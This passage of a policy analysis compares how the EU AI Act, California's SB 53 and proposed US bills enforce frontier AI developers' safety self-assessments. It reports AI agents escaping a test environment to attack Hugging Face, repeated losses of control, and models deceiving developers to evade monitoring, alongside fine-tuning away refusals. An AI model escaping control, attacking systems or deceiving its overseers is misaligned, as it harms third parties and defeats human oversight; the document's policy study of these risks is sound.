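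In California, Larkfield could simply promise "appropriate evaluations", but in the EU it needs measurable risk tiers. It chooses three for biological weapons, each with its own test scores. A model in the lowest tier is little more useful than a textbook. One in the middle tier helps a trained biologist past steps that would otherwise stop her, and one in the top tier could guide a beginner through the whole process. Larkfield writes that it will publish the weights only of lowest-tier models and will offer middle-tier models only from its own servers.

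After the outside biologists' two months of fine-tuning, the model scores in the lowest tier, though it was still improving. (Larkfield pays the biologists, and the Code requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the provider. One contract probably doesn't make them dependent, but a testing firm that earned most of its income from Larkfield would be hard to call independent.)

The decision now depends on the safety margin, which has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, as the biologists have said theirs may have. A cautious company would treat the model as middle-tier and withhold the weights. The Code supports this choice because it requires safeguards that are robust against fine-tuning and appropriate to the way the provider distributes the model. If Larkfield released the weights, anyone could train away the model's refusals, so the company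 could hardly claim that they meet this requirement.

But Larkfield chooses the margin, and it decides that a small one is enough. It finds the risk acceptable and publishes the weights. The AI Office receives the company's reasons the same day and the biologists' results three weeks later. The Office's scientists might well conclude that the margin was far too small and that Larkfield had broken its duty to mitigate the risk, but by then thousands of people would have the model.

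### Withdrawing a model after people have downloaded it

The Commission could still order Larkfield to withdraw the model. Larkfield would take down its download page and stop serving the model to European customers. Established companies in Europe would probably stop building products on it, if only on their lawyers' advice, and people who wanted the model would have to find a copy elsewhere. So the order would slow the model's spread a little.

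Larkfield could not delete the copies of its model that people had already downloaded. The Code includes recall among the measures a provider may have to take, which makes sense for a car because the owner wants the brakes repaired. But someone who downloaded Larkfield's model to work on a pathogen has no reason to delete it, and Larkfield doesn't know who that person is. The Code's security rules reflect this, since a provider's duty to protect its weights ends when it makes them public.

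A withdrawal order also costs an open-weight developer less. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. This is plausible for a company that sells access to a hosted model, because it would immediately lose its European customers. If Larkfield gives the weights away, it has less revenue to lose. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weaker against open-weight releases, which nobody can undo, than against hosted ones, where withdrawal works.

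The Code's examples of safeguards include a way round the problem, staged access, in which a provider doesn't publish the weights at first. If Larkfield offered the model only from its own servers for six months, the AI Office could read the full report, ask questions and run its own tests while a withdrawal order would still be effective. Publishing the weights later would probably count as a material change to the model, which would require Larkfield to complete a new assessment first. But Larkfield could send the updated report up to five business days after approving it, and by then the weights could be online.

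The Commission's best opportunity comes earlier, in the months between notification and release. It has the framework and knows the model is coming, so it could see that Larkfield plans to publish the weights and ask about the safety margin before the biologists have finished. The AI Office would have to notice the plan and act quickly, because Larkfield is not obliged to wait.

### Should providers set their own thresholds?

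The obvious criticism of the Code is that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, although most of that risk falls on other people. Two companies could both follow the procedure, get identical test results, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

In defense of the Code, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that companies must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they have to decide whether to release a model, because by then they would be tempted to be lenient. It adds that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, which lets outsiders judge them. CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing, and expects it to improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

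The first reply works well for the tiers. A company that has written down a test score can't easily pretend it meant a different one, and if it changes the framework it must record how and why. The AI Office can also challenge a weak threshold, because the framework must be state of the art and the provider must justify its criteria. California has no equivalent power over a company whose framework commits it to too little. But the reply works less well for the safety margin, which leaves room for judgment when a company is most eager to release. The promised public scrutiny is also limited, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive details.

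The Commission could answer the criticism by setting thresholds itself, but it would have to know which test scores correspond to real danger, and nobody knows this well yet. A bad official threshold would apply to every company, whereas under the Code the AI Office can compare the thresholds that different companies set and press those with weaker ones to match the stronger. This seems a fair reason to let providers set thresholds first, but it becomes less persuasive as the AI Office collects more reports.

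The AI Office may also have too few specialists to examine those reports properly. The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a new panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's model and suspect the provider of breaking the rules. Few providers have models in the top class, which is why Touzet wants regulators to concentrate on them.

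These measures should let the AI Office read a few dozen reports a year and spot an implausible one, but they may not let it test a model from scratch, which Larkfield's biologists couldn't finish in two months. If the AI Office can't do that testing, it will have to rely on the provider's tests even when it doubts the provider's conclusion.

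## Detecting and penalising a wrong or false self-assessment

An authority that relies on a developer's own tests still has to find out when the developer has misread or lied about them, and then make the breach cost the developer more than proper testing would have. How hard this is depends on what the developer did wrong.

### Four ways to get it wrong

Larkfield's biologists spent two months on the model and could not say whether it would help someone make a pathogen. The table shows three ways Larkfield could mishandle that result, and one way it could do everything properly and still be mistaken.

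| Failure | Larkfield's version | Who can penalise it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Announces that the biologists found the model harmless | California, under SB 53 or its older Unfair Competition Law; the European Commission, for misleading answers to its requests | Under SB 53, that the statement was materially false or misleading, and either dishonest or unreasonable |
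| Careless determination | Reports the tests honestly but ignores the biologists' warning | The European Commission | That the company broke its duty to assess and reduce the risk, at least through negligence |
| Breach of its own plan | Promises four months of testing and stops after two | California, under SB 53 | What the plan required, and that the company didn't do it |
| Careful determination that proves wrong | Tests for four months and finds nothing, but a student later discovers a cheap way to bring out the ability | Nobody | |

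A company's breach of its own framework is usually the easiest violation to prove, and honesty is the weakest defence against it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was honest and reasonable, but it makes no such exception to the duty to follow the framework. If Larkfield broke its framework because it sincerely misread it, it would still be in violation, and its sincerity could at most reduce the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation.

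California and the EU differ most over carelessness, which SB 1047 would have covered and SB 53 doesn't.

No frontier law fines a developer for a self-assessment that was careful but wrong. The Commission could order Larkfield to withdraw the model, but it can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. This makes sense if fines are meant to make companies test properly, since Larkfield had already done so. Victims would have to sue for compensation in the civil courts.

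### How the news reaches an enforcer

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
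- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers addressed opponents' concerns in part by narrowing some of the other categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A cyberattack that injured nobody and cost hospitals $900 million would probably not be reportable, because the act's threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion.

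Incident reports also work badly for open weights. The 15 days start at discovery, and Larkfield can discover misuse on its own servers by reading its logs. It has no logs from other people's computers, so it may learn about an attack from the news, if anyone works out which model the attacker used. Members of the public can also send in reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

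Employees can report problems before any harm occurs. SB 53 protects those who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this but don't have to be right. If Larkfield fired an engineer after such a report, she would have to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. Larkfield would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates on what the company has done, and brief its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses.

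These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also removed contractors, so SB 53 doesn't protect Larkfield's outside biologists. They know better than anyone that the tests were inconclusive, but their contract may forbid them to talk.

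A state that suspects a self-assessment is wrong or false needs documents to investigate it. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies only to the unredacted versions of published documents, so it doesn't cover raw test logs or, for example, an email in which a biologist asked for more time. An attorney general can subpoena such records, if they still exist and the company cooperates.

Annual audits would catch some wrong or false self-assessments without anyone first having to suspect a problem. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, and its auditors won't catch a company's promise that was too weak from the start. In the EU, companies routinely send the AI Office evidence in a Model Report, but they select and describe most of it themselves.

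Outsiders can compare a company's framework with its transparency report. This costs the state nothing and can begin on release day. But outsiders see only what the company published, so they find contradictions more easily than omissions.

### What penalty would deter Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's framework promises four months of testing, and the company is tempted to stop after two. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise if

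p × F > G

where p is the chance that the state detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the breach. Suppose that releasing the model two months early is worth $40 million to Larkfield. If the state catches one such breach in four, the penalty has to exceed $160 million.

SB 53 caps the penalty at a fixed sum per violation. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 capped it at 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. For Larkfield's $1 billion model, those caps would be about $100 million and $300 million. The EU caps the penalty at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is also $300 million for Larkfield.

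| Law | Most that Larkfield could pay for one violation | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a $40 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible, even if punishment is certain |
| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million | Impossible, even if punishment is certain |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Impossible, even if punishment is certain |
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | $100 million, then $300 million | Over 40 per cent, then over 13 per cent |
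| EU AI Act | $300 million | Over 13 per cent |

The committee lists the cut in SB 53's penalty ceiling, from $10 million to $1 million, among the concessions to opponents. Larkfield takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and neither ceiling would stop a company of its size from taking a $40 million shortcut. The cut matters more to a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, for which $10 million would be about 2 per cent of a year's revenue.

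SB 53 sets its penalty per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. In one early release, a developer might breach its framework, file a misleading report and make a false press statement, for a total of $3 million in fines. Even if every violation were punished, Larkfield would have to commit more than 40 before the fines exceeded its gain.

The formula also leaves out other influences on a company's decision. Some managers would keep the promise anyway, if only to avoid a public finding against the company. But the figures in the table are maximums, which a court would rarely impose for a first offence. The company's belief about its chance of being caught matters more than the true chance, so a regulator that has never fined anyone may deter very little even if the maximum fine is high.

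### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's published plan, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

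OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

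The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, had written the sponsors' overview of the SB 1047 amendments. He read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

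Part of this dispute is about what the framework means, which a judge could settle by reading it, but SB 53 has no rule for interpreting ambiguous wording. If courts accept the developer's interpretation whenever the wording allows it, writing a vague framework becomes even safer for the developer. And if a company can "clarify" its framework in a release document, it could weaken a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient and skip the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change. OpenAI's reading may still be right. A model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, so it would be reasonable to require the extra safeguards only for models that can.

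The other part is factual. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how autonomous the model was, because the tests and the experts' reasoning were inside the company. The Midas Project could find a possible breach by comparing two public documents, but proving it would probably take a subpoena.

State Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Such secrecy is normal for prosecutors, but it weakens the law's effect on other companies. If an investigation ended quietly because OpenAI's reading of the law was correct, other developers would not learn which reading was correct.

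### The legal aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The incident probably did not meet the act's definitions. No deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion were reported, and the only remaining category covers models that deceive their developer, whereas the agents' main target was another company.

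The first formal demand came from states without a frontier AI law. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked OpenAI to stop the type of test that had led to the intrusion until it could show that it could run such tests safely. They also told it to protect whistleblowers and to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any notes that its agents had left for future versions of themselves. They warned that a court could punish OpenAI for destroying such evidence. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to keep most of these documents.

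OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law. In a post on 21 August, it proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents. The duty would cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which describes the intrusion fairly well. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford such monitoring, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

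The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it might be too late. By early October Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, which doesn't connect either bill with OpenAI's proposal. The two new AI laws named in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) protect children from companion chatbots and from toys that contain chatbots. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the amendment failed.

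Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena at the end of that month. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers at the same time. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor* reports, citing Reuters, that Bonta's was the first formal American enforcement investigation to focus on the dangers of AI agents acting on their own.

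California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and later admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

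The complaint also shows that a subpoena can produce little information. The state says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also says the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

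The two older laws cover conduct that SB 53 does not. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge the careless testing as unfair and the reassuring statements as fraudulent. In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A court that accepted this argument might not need to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework. But no court has ruled on these claims, and laws this broad give developers little idea in advance of what they must do.

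California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations and held both named OpenAI entities responsible for each, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted one misleading safety statement once for each of 100,000 Californian customers, the total for one defendant would be $250 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Given OpenAI's size, the fine could matter less than the order the state is seeking, which, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), would force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments.

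Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law also lets private parties sue. A few days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing the harm their models cause, and they seek a court order but no penalties. Private enforcement helps when an attorney general is too busy or too friendly with the industry to act. But private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for a campaign group.

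### Fining the company or the officer

SB 53's penalties apply to the company, so at Larkfield the shareholders pay, while the executive who approved the release may already have collected a bonus for meeting the launch date.

A fine on the executive could be much smaller than one on the company and still deter, because she gains much less from a breach. If the state catches one breach in four, a fine has to exceed four times the gain. That means more than $1.6 million for an executive whose bonus is $400,000, and more than $160 million for Larkfield, which gains $40 million. But Larkfield could promise to reimburse the executive, and that gain would give it a strong reason to. A law that fines officers therefore has to stop companies from paying those fines.

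In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. This shows that a state can pursue a chief executive under general law even when no AI statute requires his signature, though the case doesn't concern a safety determination.

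Personal penalties suit lies better than mistakes, because an officer who knows that a statement is false can avoid the penalty by refusing to sign it. If an honest misjudgment could also ruin officers, they would probably demand a great deal of money to sign, or arrange not to hear about the engineers' doubts. The company might also choose a junior employee to sign. For careless tests and broken plans, where a dozen people may each have made a small error, fining the company is fairer, and liability is easier to prove. A fine also gives Larkfield a reason to fix whatever allowed the errors to add up.

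### Penalties before and after harm

SB 1047 as passed would have reserved civil penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 allows them even for a breach that hurt nobody. Suppose inspectors would catch one in ten of Larkfield's shortcuts, whether or not harm followed. By the formula, a penalty above $400 million would outweigh its $40 million gain. If the state had to wait for harm, and only one shortcut in a thousand led to harm traceable to the model, the penalty would have to exceed $40 billion, or four years of Larkfield's revenue.

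Penalising companies only after harm occurs also makes the penalty depend on luck. If two companies skipped the same tests and a terrorist happened to download and use only one of their models, only that company would face a penalty.

There are decent arguments for waiting until harm occurs. The enforcer then knows where to look and has good evidence that the missing precaution mattered. Without that evidence, an attorney general could spend her time on late paperwork, or fine a company over a test that would have found nothing. Lawmakers can deal with much of this by scaling the penalty to the severity of the violation, as SB 53 does, so that a company pays much less for filing a document late than for concealing a test result.

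SB 53's main weakness here is that a developer can be fined without having caused harm, but has to report most kinds of incident only when they cause harm. The Attorney General could fine Larkfield for a broken promise that injured nobody, but Larkfield would usually have no duty to report it. The Attorney General would have to hear about it from an employee, an observant outsider or, as at Hugging Face, the victim.

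## Government powers to stop a release the developer has judged safe

A fine can punish Larkfield for publishing a dangerous model, but it can't stop the publication. Some American proposals would therefore combine self-certification with an emergency power. Larkfield could release its model without permission, but an official or a judge could order it to withhold or withdraw the model.

A power to stop a release can be nearly useless or close to a veto, depending on how lawmakers write it. They have to decide what triggers it, who gives the order, how much the government must prove and whether a judge must agree first. How long the process takes and whether it can happen before release also matter.

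### SB 1047's injunctions and deletion orders

Under the March 2024 text of SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the act. A court could then have issued an injunction, shut the model down, or ordered the developer to delete the model and its weights. It could have ordered an injunction or deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state therefore had to show both a violation and a danger, but these overlapped because releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was itself a violation. The text set no minimum number of deaths for a threat to public safety.

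The bill that passed in August no longer mentioned deletion. But it required harm or an imminent threat for civil penalties and not for injunctions. In this respect the amended bill was stronger, because the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a careless release even when it didn't meet the condition for a fine.

Deletion is a harsh remedy, since it would destroy the result of $1 billion worth of Larkfield's computing. It would permanently end the danger if the model existed only on Larkfield's servers. If thousands of people already had the weights, deleting Larkfield's copy would leave theirs intact.

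### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July. Its definition of catastrophic risk mostly follows SB 53's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But it also covers a model's help with a "cyber weapon", which could include the step-by-step attack on hospitals that SB 53 seems to leave out.

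The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to allow time for it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. To keep the restriction in place longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding.

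Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional questions. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Larkfield could therefore lose 45 days to a provisional order based on weak evidence, and if the Secretary then let the order lapse, a judge might never consider whether it was justified.

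A developer that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, about 15 times Larkfield's daily cost of delay on the earlier figures. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A website distributing the weights on Larkfield's behalf might have to remove them, but the order wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the model and was working alone.

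### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico obtained it. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft requires the same scale of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

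In comments that thezvi reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of Encode objects strongly to what Commerce would have to prove. On his reading, the department must explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the imminent catastrophe, and the judge must not defer to its view. The draft also tells the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, but gives no such instruction about the harm of refusing one. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since preventing it is the whole reason for the request. The requirement to rule out every alternative is harder to overcome, because a developer can nearly always suggest one more safeguard.

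Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a court should apply a meaningful standard but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws but offered only further discussion of the power to stop a model.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as reasonable, and federal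 officials would presumably have the same trouble applying that word as courts might. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases and companies to be able to challenge those decisions in federal court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

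| | SB 1047, March 2024 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A violation, plus harm or an imminent threat to public safety | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from three listed sources | A model that officials consider unsafe |
| Who gives the order | A state court | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | Not settled |
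| What the government must show | An ordinary civil case | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A detailed case that no alternative would work | Not settled |
| Must a court agree first? | Yes | No | Yes | Not settled, but companies could go to court |
| Speed | As fast as a court will act | At once, when the developer receives the order | As fast as a court will act | Not settled |
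| Can it act before release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latest known status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In House committees, September 2026 | Private draft, November 2026 | Senators' own draft, October 2026 |

The House status comes from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), dated 5 November, still describes the company's text as an early, private draft. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the three senators had drafted their own bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. They may also have to wait for a different president, since Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate.

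### Fifty people, a billion dollars and the word "imminent"

Some critics want lower thresholds so that the power covers smaller disasters. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government couldn't use the power in Anthropic's draft against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. thezvi argues that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, since it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion of damage.

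That last argument isn't quite right, because the test in both bills is the risk of such harm, not whether it has happened. Agents that have broken out of a test environment might pose that risk even if they did little damage. But an official would have to argue that from an incident that looked fairly minor. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the resulting gap in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, but the government could "still only act on large events".

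Cimino defends Anthropic's threshold by saying it comes directly from California law. The numbers do, but SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a company must write about and which incidents it must report. A threshold that is too high does far more damage when it determines whether the government may stop a release. SB 53 also doesn't require a catastrophic risk to be imminent, and its list of weapons includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, whereas press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention only biological ones. Cimino accepts that it is probably time to revisit the thresholds.

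The word "imminent" may matter more than either number. Suppose a group downloads Larkfield's weights, spends a year developing a pathogen with the model's help, and then releases it. An order blocking publication could prevent this only if it came before Larkfield published the weights, when the attack was still more than a year away. If "imminent" refers to the attack, a judge would have to refuse the order at that point, and by the time the attack was close, the group would already have the weights.

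The FRONTIER Act may avoid this problem. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable risk of harm. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, not the harm, and the risk is present as soon as Larkfield is ready to release a dangerous model. Larkfield's lawyers would reply that the word "imminent" would then add almost nothing. A court would have to choose between these readings, but Congress could settle the question by specifying that the risk from an irreversible release counts as imminent if the release is about to happen.

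Comparing costs would be another way to decide. By the figures used earlier, a two-month delay costs Larkfield $40 million and a disaster costs $10 billion. A 45-day order therefore costs the company about $30 million, and the break-even point is

$30 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.003

So the order is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. The threshold should be somewhat higher, because users also lose by waiting. The FRONTIER Act compares a model's benefits with its risks only as a benchmark for outside assessors. The Secretary has to answer the question about imminence instead.

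Cimino also notes that victims of a disaster below the threshold could still sue. The prospect of lawsuits might make Larkfield more careful, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the stop power comes too late, since a court can award damages only to people the model has already hurt.

The systems also differ in who has to deal with uncertainty, such as the biologists' inconclusive report. An approval system would require Larkfield to remove the doubt before publishing, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge of a danger that the best-informed experts couldn't confirm. The FRONTIER Act falls in between. A Secretary might base a provisional order on the biologists' doubts and make further testing the way to get it lifted, and 45 days would cover most of the two extra months the biologists wanted.

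### The June 2026 suspension and the fear of abuse

The federal government has already stopped two models without using any of these laws. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June 2026 because of restrictions under American export controls, which normally govern what companies may supply to foreigners. According to The News, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. The stop worked because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off.

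The suspension helps explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, CNA reports, so Anthropic has good reason to worry about an official who can stop its main product single-handedly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi also quotes, thinks Anthropic's proposed power to stop a release is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but he grants that emergency powers are among the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. thezvi takes the danger of abuse seriously too, but concludes from the events of June that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue later, and that a formal power companies could quickly challenge would be better than improvised use of export law.

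These positions are closer than they sound. Cimino compares the draft to emergency powers over workplace hazards, and thezvi notes that under the workplace safety law a judge can grant a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A court can therefore act nearly as fast as a Secretary. If Congress still required a judge's order but dropped the requirement to rule out every alternative, it could guard against abuse with a delay of perhaps a day or two.

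Both bills would also limit any repeat of the June suspension. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still use export law if the real reason was something else, such as keeping technology from a rival country. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft describe a ban on suspensions by any department other than Commerce, while Cimino writes that the draft doesn't replace export controls. These could both be true, because Commerce administers many of those controls.

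### What would happen to state laws

Each of the federal proposals would displace some state law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports. The word "new" leaves it unclear what would happen to laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

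The federal bill would reimpose much the same duties on developers, and some would be stricter. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But the federal ban on false statements would be narrower. It covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in its transparency report, while SB 53 covers misleading claims about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. If Larkfield's chief executive misled a journalist about the biologists' results, California would probably have to rely on its general consumer-protection law, which the bill leaves in place.

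The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to get outside approval before a release if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk, so a state could not replace self-certification with licensing for these dangers. A state might still be able to ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature once voted to do. Such a ban isn't obviously about disclosure, audits or incident reports, though developers would certainly dispute that.

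*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would displace state law in the same three areas but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Calvin says the draft would also prevent states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. If Calvin has read the draft correctly, passing it might remove that remedy and leave only the federal procedure, which has a higher burden of proof.

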